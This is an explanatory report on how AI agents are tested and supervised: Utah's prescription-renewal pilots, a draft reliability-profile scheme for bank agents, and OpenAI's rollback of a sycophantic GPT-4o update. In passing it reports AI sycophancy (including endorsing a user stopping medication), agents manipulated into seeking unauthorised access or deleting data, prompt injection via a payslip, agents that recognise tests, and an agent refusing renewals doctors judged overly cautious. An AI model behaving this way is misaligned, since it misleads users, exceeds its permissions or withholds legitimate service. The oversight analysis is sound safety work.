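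Two other pilots have numerical thresholds. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. The thresholds in the table come from a comparison of Legion and Doctronic by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

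Nolla Health's agent goes further by diagnosing acne and writing new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the agent can choose among eight creams and gels. A "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must block the agent from prescribing.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
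| Review before issue | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Threshold for moving on | No number in the signed agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

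A lower threshold for acne creams than for antidepressants makes sense, because the likely harm from a wrong cream is skin irritation. By the same reasoning, the blood thinners in Doctronic's pilot should have the strictest threshold. Doctronic's contract names measures for the first phase, including the rate of agreement with doctors, but sets no required values for them. The office could approve the second phase at 91% agreement or refuse it at 97% without breaching the contract.

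Doctronic also measures the share of requests that the agent approves. A high share could mean that most patients were stable or that the agent approved requests too readily, so this measure can't show whether the agent is safe.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports data the state released in May 2026, covering the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the rest. The agent declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought it was right in 69% of these and overly cautious in 31%.

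Overall agreement with the first doctor was therefore

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85

or 85%. That sounds high, but many requests are easy. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, doctors favoured renewal in about 74% of all cases. A program that renewed everything without reading a word would have agreed with them 74% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this sort of easy agreement. It is

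κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Chance agreement is what two reviewers would reach if each approved the usual share of requests at random. Here it is 61%, which gives a kappa of about 0.6. The agent was clearly telling cases apart, but it was a good way from matching the doctors.

The same problem could affect Legion's threshold. If doctors would renew 99% of requests, a program that renewed everything would have an 89% chance of reaching over 98% agreement on 250 requests. A regulator should therefore set a separate minimum agreement rate for the requests that doctors would refuse. Doctronic's contract at least requires it to report agreement separately for approvals and refusals.

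The state also gives a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. If the second doctor had also checked the 91% that the first approved, and objected to 5% of those, both doctors would have approved only 86% of the renewals.

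Utah makes a better argument in its slides for the medical board, where it says that clinicians agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. An agent can't be expected to do much better than that, and if one did, its reviewers might be deferring to it. But an agent could match that rate and still make worse mistakes than doctors do when it disagrees with them.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published risk scale, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk".

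All these figures depend on Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. In its proposal before launch, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewals, and the study poorly predicted how often doctors would accept the agent's renewals.

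Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests because many escalations were unnecessary. The unnecessary ones made up about 9% of all requests. By the 98% threshold worked out earlier for wrong doses, loosening the rules is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 50 of the newly approved requests is wrong. Doctors upheld 69% of the current escalations, so Doctronic would have to identify the other 31% very accurately.

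Tuning would also change the agent, so the cases doctors had already reviewed would provide little evidence on whether the new version should have less supervision.

### What 250 cases can establish

Even if the agent doesn't change, 250 cases leave a lot of uncertainty about how often doctors would agree with it. If doctors agree in 245 cases, the observed rate is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99%. At the low end, doctors would disagree with about one decision in 20.

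Legion needs *over* 98%, so it must reach 246. The table shows the probability that it would, assuming that the requests are independent.

| True agreement rate | Probability of at least 246 agreements in 250 |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 99% | 89% |

The test is good at stopping agents whose true agreement rate is 96%, but it passes about one in eight with a rate of 97% and stops about one in nine with a rate of 99%. To be 95% confident that an agent's true rate is above 98%, Utah could allow no more than one disagreement in 250. To be equally confident of a rate above 99% in Legion's second stage, it could allow no more than four in 1,000, but the actual threshold allows nine.

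Nolla's first stage would provide even weaker evidence. With 95 agreements in its first 100 patients, the interval would be about 89% to 98%. According to the office's FAQ, the requirement applies across "hundreds of cases", which would narrow the interval.

Testing each medication group separately also makes it more likely that an agent will pass in at least one group by luck. If Doctronic's agent had a true rate of 97% in all nine groups and the state applied Legion's first threshold to each, the chance of this would be 71%. The state could reduce this risk by asking for more cases in the groups where errors do the most harm.

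Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so it is harder to rule out. If nobody is seriously harmed in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the law firm's test memos. If nobody is seriously harmed in any of the 1,250 cases in the first two phases, the limit is about 0.24%. At that rate, a service that issued 100,000 renewals a year would seriously harm 240 people a year.

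Those limits depend on somebody noticing the harm, but a patient with a 90-day supply may fall ill after the doctors finish reviewing the case.

The third phase relies on sampling. Suppose the agent issues 2,000 renewals in a month and four contain a serious error. A 5% random sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of the four, and a 10% sample has a 34% chance. Over a year, with 48 such errors, the chances rise to 91% and 99%. Sampling can reveal a persistent fault, but it may take months, during which wrong renewals continue, and it works only if the reviewing doctor recognises the error. Reviewing a larger share of blood-thinner renewals than of vitamin renewals would catch dangerous faults sooner.

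Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. At 10%, doctors would review about 100 of those cases, and the upper limit on the rate of serious harm, based on the first two phases, would be about 0.9% instead of 0.24%.

### A doctor who sees only what the agent gathered

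More cases would not help if agreement were the wrong standard. The doctors used the information the agent had collected to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, neither the agent nor the doctor knows about it. The agent may then renew metformin and the doctor may approve it, and the state would count this as an agreement.

The office's memorandum lists information that a full medical record can contain but a Surescripts record may lack, including blood pressure, laboratory results, new diagnoses, unusual allergic reactions and hospital letters. A hospital may have stopped a drug last month while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data.

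Reviewers may also accept too much of what the agent proposes, as the physicians in Pakistan did with flawed diagnostic advice. A high agreement rate can therefore reflect a good agent, missing information or inattentive doctors.

The state replies that ordinary care often works with the same gaps. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and busy clinics approve renewals in batches. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Requiring full records would hold Doctronic to a standard that several human services don't meet and would exclude patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

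The point about consistency is fair, but the memorandum concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist can talk to them face to face. Past results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's agent deals with.

The office chose to recommend access to records or a free telehealth appointment and record why patients decline, rather than require one of them or change nothing. One reason was that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase. But if nobody has fetched a kidney result, the doctor can only ask for it, as reviewers did when they wanted more information.

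The memorandum proposes firmer rules for some drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. They would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about day 90. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules don't depend on how well the agent weighs the evidence, so they protect against missing information better than a high agreement rate does.

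The policy of recommending records also makes it possible to test the agreement rate. Where patients consent, a doctor could decide from the full record without seeing the agent's recommendation, and the state could compare the doctor's decision with the agent's. Patients who share their records may differ from those who refuse, so the result might not apply to everyone, but it would give the first estimate of how often the agent and its reviewers are both wrong about the same case.

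### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, the board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, not a clerical task, because a doctor may need to change the dose or check for side effects and interactions. It also warned that a patient who keeps refilling without assessment may spend years on an outdated treatment.

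The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation data.

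The reply deals well with the immediate danger. It is less convincing about the later phases, because the main reason for not suspending the pilot was physician review, which the pilot is meant to reduce. The board and the state may disagree less on the central question than their letters suggest. In a memorandum two weeks later, the state accepted that recent clinical information matters most in long-term care, and it then removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital.

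Other critics made similar points. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewals often need individual judgement about overdue tests and new medicines. It cited an article by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch, instead of mostly accepting the company's word.

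That last objection is hard to answer, because Doctronic could have run its agent on old renewal requests with known outcomes before any patient used it. Stanford Law School gives a more favourable view in its summary of a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), crediting the pilot with meaningful safeguards such as the initial physician review and automatic escalation.

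The state's best argument for proceeding is that refusing a renewal can also do harm. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. After three months the office had only anecdotes about convenience and help in other languages, and still lacked the robust evidence of benefit it needs to decide how much risk is acceptable.

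The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A company confident in its agent should have little need for such a clause. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice waiver and to stop applying the cap to renewals. It now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance against it.

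### Deliberate misuse, federal regulators and outside evaluators

Agreement rates come mostly from honest patients, so they are little use for judging how the agent handles people who try to trick it. An outside team tried to trick it and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. A fixed block on a class of drugs is much harder to bypass by persuasion than a model's judgement. But the office's claim about harm is limited to typical users, so deliberate misuse needs a separate test with its own minimum standard.

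Federal regulators have stayed out of the dispute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah maintains that its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority. For now, the state's thresholds are the main official test these agents face.

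Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch. The slow progress reflects well on the state, since the original plan would have allowed an early move to reviewing prescriptions after they were issued. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision from the office.

That month the state approved three more pilots, for Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI's agent renews long-term medicines for stable adults, and Expect Fitness drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans that physical therapists review at first. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Utah also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University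 of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings.

The October expansion also gives third-party evaluators a larger role. They will vet new proposals, and the office's FAQ describes independent auditors who examine decision logs and stress-test an agent's safeguards. This addresses the weakness of relying on a company's own doctors, as long as the evaluators can see more than the agent's summary of each case.

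Nolla's pilot has safeguards that Doctronic's lacked at the start. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. If there is a severe adverse event or critical system failure, the pilot immediately returns to full human review.

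## The Agent Reliability Profile and what bank supervisors ask

Utah's agreement rates describe one company's agent in one set-up, and they become much less useful when the company changes the software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for banks that records an agent's set-up, the limits within which it works reliably, and the changes that would invalidate the claim that it is reliable. The document covers an agent's tendencies in less detail than a Machine Mindprint does, but it covers the permissions and safeguards around the agent in much more detail.

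The paper is a working draft dated September 2026. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. He and two of the other five authors work at MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks. They argue that its non-profit status reduces commercial conflicts of interest. That is fair, but as a benchmark builder, MLCommons still gains if banks adopt a scheme that uses a benchmark.

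Each profile covers a single *deployment*, which is a particular model version together with the software that runs it, its tools and credentials, its environment, and a named owner. A product that can only read a test database poses different risks from the same product with live credentials, so the two need separate profiles. Hardy and colleagues found that their rankings of complete systems were much more reliable than their rankings of models, which supports this choice.

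Hsu and colleagues illustrate one level of autonomy with a bank's loan agent that pulls an applicant's credit record, verifies their income and fills in the application, but waits for a loan officer's approval before each write to the bank's systems. The other details of the example below are invented.

### The loan agent's boundary

The core of the profile is a claim that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment D, the boundary is

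S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the *autonomy tier*, which depends on what the agent does alone and on who takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests only | Nobody, because a person does the task | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafts an email about a fee change |
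| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | The loan agent |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at defined hazards | The person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates unfamiliar patterns |
| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

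An agent gets the label U, for "unprofiled", if nobody has specified its limits or its fallback. The bank must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is inattentive. Risk also depends on what the agent is permitted to do. An agent that reads files all night without supervision can do less damage than one that drafts a wire transfer for a busy employee to approve with one click. The profile therefore records factors such as how sensitive the data is and how many people the agent affects.

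O is the *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The draft lists 52 candidate uses in finance, one of which is consumer underwriting. A bank would narrow that use down by customer group, jurisdiction, data and the consequences of failure.

A⁺ and A⁻ are the sets of permitted and prohibited actions. The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, which range from reading records to creating other agents and include contacting customers and moving funds. The classes are broad, which is one reason to write down both sets. For example, filling in an application and changing a customer's registered address are both internal writes, but a bank may want to allow only the first.

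C is the *control envelope*, the safeguards around the agent. The draft's catalogue lists 55 of them, such as spending caps, restricted credentials and a tested off switch.

The claim is meant to be falsifiable, so each part needs a test that it could fail. These tests would suit the loan agent.

| Part | Loan agent's entry | A result that would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| T | T2, with an officer approving each write | Officers routinely approve wrong entries that testers have planted in the queue |
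| O | Personal loans up to $20,000 for existing customers in one state | The agent processes a small business's application instead of stopping |
| A⁺ | Read, calculate, draft, recommend, fill in applications | The agent's credentials would also let it approve a loan |
| A⁻ | Contact customers, move funds, change addresses or permissions | The agent emails an applicant because of an instruction hidden in a payslip |
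| C | Approval gate, read-only access to credit records, full log | The bank's system accepts a write that no officer has approved |

The test of A⁺ can fail even if the agent has never misbehaved, because permission to approve loans invalidates the claim whether or not the agent has used it.

The test of T concerns the officers more than the agent. Under the draft, an agent belongs in T2 only if the approval log shows that officers really review entries, taking time over them, editing some and rejecting others. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings. A low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is very good, so the draft adds planted errors to check whether officers catch them, similar to those suggested earlier for pharmacists. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which approval times or catch rates should separate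 the tiers. They also want protections for staff, because a bank could misuse the results to punish reviewers.

T3 may be too generous a label for an agent designed to wait for approval at every write. A T3 agent asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, and this agent may have no such triggers. If the officers reviewing its writes approve everything, nobody is dealing with the hard cases. U would be a better label until the bank adds those triggers.

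Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose the loan agent can't move funds, but another program automatically pays out any loan whose application meets its rules. The agent could then cause a payment by entering a wrong income. For systems of several agents, Hsu and colleagues would record and test the combined action. A bank should do the same when the other program is ordinary software.

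### What the issued profile contains

S(D) defines where the agent may work but not how well it works. The issued profile adds the evidence:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with a source for every entry. The source may be a measurement, the running configuration, a policy document or the owner's word. The bank must also mark where evidence is missing. If a policy gives the loan agent read-only access to credit records but the agent's credential lets it change them, the profile must show the conflict.

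F is the set of floors. Failing any one of them blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high, which avoids the problem with weighted averages in the Machine Mindprint example. In the draft's example of an agent that reviews suspicious transactions, the floors include no attempted prohibited actions, no invented facts in a written account, and a minimum score for recognising cases outside its domain, though the draft gives no number for that score. The same floors would suit the loan agent.

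Floors of zero reward small tests, because a bank that tests an agent more thoroughly is more likely to fail it. Suppose the loan agent attempts a prohibited action in one application in 1,000. It has a 90% chance of passing a test with 100 applications but only a 37% chance with 1,000. The profile could correct this by stating that a pass establishes a true rate below 3% after 100 applications and below 0.3% after 1,000, using the same calculation as for the law firm's test memos. The draft does not specify how many times a bank should repeat a test.

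The V component sets out how long the profile is valid and what would end it sooner. Both worked examples in the draft are valid for one month. The I component records the deployment, the issuer, the method and the signatures, so that another firm can check that nobody has altered the document.

The test plan follows from the boundary and should include routine cases, hard cases, cases just outside the domain, failures and attacks. The loan agent's testers might submit requests for $20,000 and $20,001, make the credit bureau's service time out, supply a payslip that contradicts a bank statement, or leave a request for approval unanswered for an hour. They would then report measures such as consistency and robustness, largely taken from the Princeton study, without averaging them.

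A bank should add its own minimum for accuracy. The draft's tests cover whether an agent does its task correctly, but its example floors do not set how often the agent must be right. A loan agent could stay within its boundary, invent nothing and still misread one payslip in ten.

### Three levels of assurance and a separate flag

A profile has the same layout at every level of assurance, but the evidence differs.

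- At Level 1, an *asserted* profile, the bank compiles its documents and settings and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent.
- At Level 2, a *validated* profile, the bank tests the agent in its own environment.
- At Level 3, a *verified* profile, a qualified outside assessor runs those tests and signs a report.

Level 1 takes little enough work that a bank could list all its agents. Such a list would be useful because, as Hsu and colleagues argue, many institutions struggle to establish which agents are in use and what those agents may do. But a Level 1 profile is asserted, so it records only what the bank believes it has installed. The loan agent's approval gate could be missing from the running software even if the agent's Level 1 profile looked complete.

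The levels can differ between parts of the boundary, with the two action sets sharing one level. The overall level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside firm has verified the loan agent's permissions (Level 3), and the bank has tested the approvals and safeguards (both Level 2) but only asserted the domain (Level 1). The overall level is the lowest of the four, so it is 1. A vendor therefore can't advertise an agent as Level 3 when only one part has reached that level.

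Going from Level 2 to Level 3 makes the testers more independent but doesn't improve the tests, because the assessor uses the same testing tool under the same requirements. If the scenarios contain no forged payslips, the outside firm will miss the agent's weakness to them just as the bank did. The draft also leaves open who qualifies as an assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest. Even a verified tier depends on the bank's own approval logs, since no outsider can recreate months of officers' decisions.

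For the *benchmark flag*, an outside assessor runs the agent in a shared environment, on hidden scenarios that change over time, so that a buyer can compare agents from different banks or vendors. The flag doesn't count towards the assurance level, because the shared environment has different data, tools and staff from the bank's own. A good result might help a small bank that can't afford its own testing to choose between two loan agents, but the bank would still have to check its own permissions and approval gate.

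### When the vendor updates the model

Suppose the vendor replaces the loan agent's model 12 days after the bank issued the profile. The model version is part of the deployment's identity, so the profile no longer describes the agent in use. In the draft's example of a payments agent, a new version matches an entry on the *invalidation list*, the bank suspends the profile, and its governance committee can see the suspension the same day. The committee must then decide what the loan agent may do in the meantime. It could keep the old version if the vendor allows that, or have staff make the entries.

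Some of the evidence should still apply to the new model. The credentials and the approval gate are outside the model, so the bank may only need to confirm that they haven't changed. The bank needs to repeat the behavioural tests, because the new model may treat a business loan as a personal one or follow the instruction in the payslip.

The evidence about the officers is harder to classify. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system become slower and less attentive. If the new model makes fewer mistakes, officers may read its entries less carefully, which could weaken the evidence for T2. So the bank should repeat the planted-error test some weeks after an update.

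The draft separates changes that void a profile from those that require partial retesting and those that have no effect, but it is still an open question which changes belong in each group. New types of loan, more powerful permissions or the removal of an important safeguard would normally void the loan agent's profile. The bank also can't classify changes it doesn't know about.

Large banks may also have thousands of agents to profile. By the company's account, 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform. The draft therefore gives such a platform its own profile, which sets limits on what any agent there can do. If the platform's software prevents every agent from moving funds, the loan agent's profile can refer to that guarantee instead of repeating the proof. An outside firm could verify the platform once, and most of its agents could then have cheap Level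 1 profiles. But a single breach of the platform's limits voids all of those profiles, and the breach would be hard to find by testing agents one at a time.

### What supervisors require and what they suggest

No US supervisor requires such a profile, and the main guidance on banks' models excludes agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The guidance still covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes, and is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

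If the bank uses a conventional statistical model to score loan applicants, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that supplies its data. If the agent mistook a fortnightly salary for a monthly one, the scoring model would calculate correctly from the wrong income, and validating that model alone would not reveal the error.

Even where the guidance applies, it creates no strict duty. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the guidance explicitly rules out supervisory criticism for non-compliance. The guidance excludes agents, but that does not exempt banks from managing them. Hsu and colleagues write that it directs banks to their broader risk-management practices. A commentary in American Banker argues that the agencies excluded agents largely because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. Another piece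 there complains that bankers now have to resolve the hardest questions about agents themselves.

In April, the OCC (2026) said it would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, to collect views without setting rules. In November, it issued a framework for its examiners. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority published good practice in October.

International guidance deals with agents more directly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities, and its decisions are not binding. In June 2026 it published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes its 12 practices as a menu for firms to choose from. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) confirms that the practices in the final version, published on 15 October, are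 also voluntary.

Several suggestions in the June draft match parts of the profile. They include listing the actions an agent may not take or may take only with approval, requiring two people to authorise transactions above a certain value, and giving agents only the permissions they need. Another suggestion is to investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which is close to the test for T2.

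The changes in the final version include advice that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and should oversee riskier uses more intensively, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The FSB also dropped the suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

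The old comparison between an agent and a new clerk could have misled a bank. A clerk told to get an application through by Friday already knows not to inflate the applicant's income, but an agent may need an explicit prohibition and a safeguard that enforces it. DIGIT describes a case study in the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

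Risk-based triggers may also work better than requiring approval for every write. Suppose an officer handles 40 applications a day with 12 writes each. Reviewing all 480 writes for 30 seconds each takes four hours. If only 5% needed approval, the officer could spend ten minutes on each in the same time. But nobody would check the other 456 before they took effect, so the triggers have to catch the dangerous ones. Fixed triggers, such as a large loan or two documents that disagree, are safer than relying on the agent's own confidence, which barely predicted errors for the most accurate agent in the Princeton study. In the profile's terms, the change would move the loan agent from T2 to T3, which looks like weaker supervision but might catch more errors.

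The three documents leave the bank's legal duties as they were.

| Document | Status | Relevance to the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | US guidance, with no supervisory criticism for non-compliance | Covers a conventional scoring model that the agent uses, but not the agent |
| FSB practices | Voluntary international guidance | Suggest approval triggers and closer oversight of riskier uses |
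| Agent Reliability Profile | Working draft for comment | Would state and test the agent's limits |

Under the FSB's June draft, following its practices does not release a firm from local law. In the United States, a lender may not discriminate unlawfully and must give the reasons for refusing credit, whether a clerk or an agent handled the file. The profile offers little help with either duty, because Hsu and colleagues leave fairness, explainability and consumer compliance to other frameworks. A loan agent could have a verified profile and still treat applicants differently by race, so the bank would have to test for that separately.

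### A standard form or technology-neutral supervision

The main argument for a standard profile is that outsiders can't compare descriptions that use different terms. Two banks may both report a "human in the loop" when one has an officer who reads each entry and the other has an officer who clicks through hundreds. With shared definitions, a supervisor could list every lending agent above T2 and look for outliers, and a bank could examine a vendor's agent without first learning the vendor's terms. Hsu and colleagues also warn that if an agent causes serious harm before such a framework exists, regulators may respond with crude rules that also hold back useful agents.

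Technology-neutral supervision requires the same results whatever tool a bank uses. A rule that lending decisions must be accurate and lawful, for example, needs no revision when an agent replaces a clerk or a statistical model. The FSB's June draft reports that the board and other international standard-setters favour approaches that are proportionate to risk and neutral about technology. Industry supports much of this. JPMorganChase's consultation response backed practices that are "outcomes-focused, risk-based, and proportionate". The GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial firms, replied that its members have long used AI and that the practices are well placed to help where new risks arise. Both have an interest in flexible rules, though their argument may still be sound.

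The history of the old US guidance is the best evidence for caution. Orrick reports that it led banks to spend heavily on documentation and regular validation, and that supervisors and banks applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The same could happen to a profile with 12 action classes, 55 safeguards and a monthly expiry date, even if it is voluntary. Staff might spend their time completing forms for low-risk agents that summarise meetings instead of testing the loan agent.

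But general principles alone give an examiner little to check. A bank can claim "effective human oversight", a sensible aim, without measuring anything. The T2 test makes the claim measurable by checking whether officers catch planted errors. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the final FSB report as warning that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or prompts. An invalidation list likewise provides a procedure for handling such changes.

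The two approaches are compatible if supervisors standardise the terms and leave the limits to judgement. The draft is already close to this, since it describes a bank's safeguards without prescribing them. Supervisors could ask every bank how it knows that its loan officers review the agent's work, and accept a profile as one possible answer. Singapore's central bank is more prescriptive about safeguards. Its reference model of July 2026, which Hsu and colleagues discuss, checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action takes effect, which would enforce the boundary that a profile describes.

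### Whether the profile predicts anything

The draft contains no profile of a real agent, only illustrations, so it can't show whether agents with better profiles cause fewer incidents. Hsu and colleagues leave the question of which measures predict real incidents to future research, and write that the profile needs "predictive utility" to become a standard. They also ask whether tests with planted errors predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work.

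Even the vocabulary is untested, and the first planned step is to check whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same terms. For the loan agent, one could easily class filling in an application as an internal write and the other as submitting a case, which is harder to undo. If trained reviewers often disagreed, a supervisor comparing agents across banks would partly be comparing how reviewers describe them.

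The second and third steps are to produce asserted profiles for real agents and then to test those agents. Hsu and colleagues would count the testing as a success if it produced surprising results, such as a safeguard that exists on paper but not in the running system. This is a good first target, because a bank that discovers that its loan agent can release funds has learnt something useful whether or not the profile predicts incidents. The plan also allows for stopping if asserted profiles turn out to be expensive or nobody uses them to make decisions.

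Other limits would remain after a successful trial. Banks have reasons to describe their agents favourably, and Levels 1 and 2 rely on the banks' own evidence. Banks with old computer systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach, which makes the boundary uncertain. The draft also leaves open how to protect the benchmark from agents that recognise tests.

Large banks can test whether a profile predicts incidents more easily than a clinic can, because they have far more agents to compare. BNY's platform, for example, already supports more than 125 AI uses. A bank would have to compare agents that do similar work, because a lending agent has more chances to cause harm than one that summarises meetings. Agents on one platform also share faults, so they may provide much less evidence than the same number from different banks. Even a large bank would therefore probably need to pool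 its records with other banks.

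## Behaviour that changes after release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how to monitor for drift

A bank can suspend an agent's behavioural profile when the vendor changes the model, but only if it knows about the change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with little publicity because it expected the effects to be subtle. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

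### How the flattery passed OpenAI's tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's *sycophancy* included flattering people, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit post in which a user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

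The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. In one stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is compatible with the later explanation.

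Before release, the new version generally did well on tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. This was weak evidence of quality, because the training had rewarded answers that users liked, and a trial that measured the same kind of approval was unlikely to reveal that users liked being flattered.

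Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were positive, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

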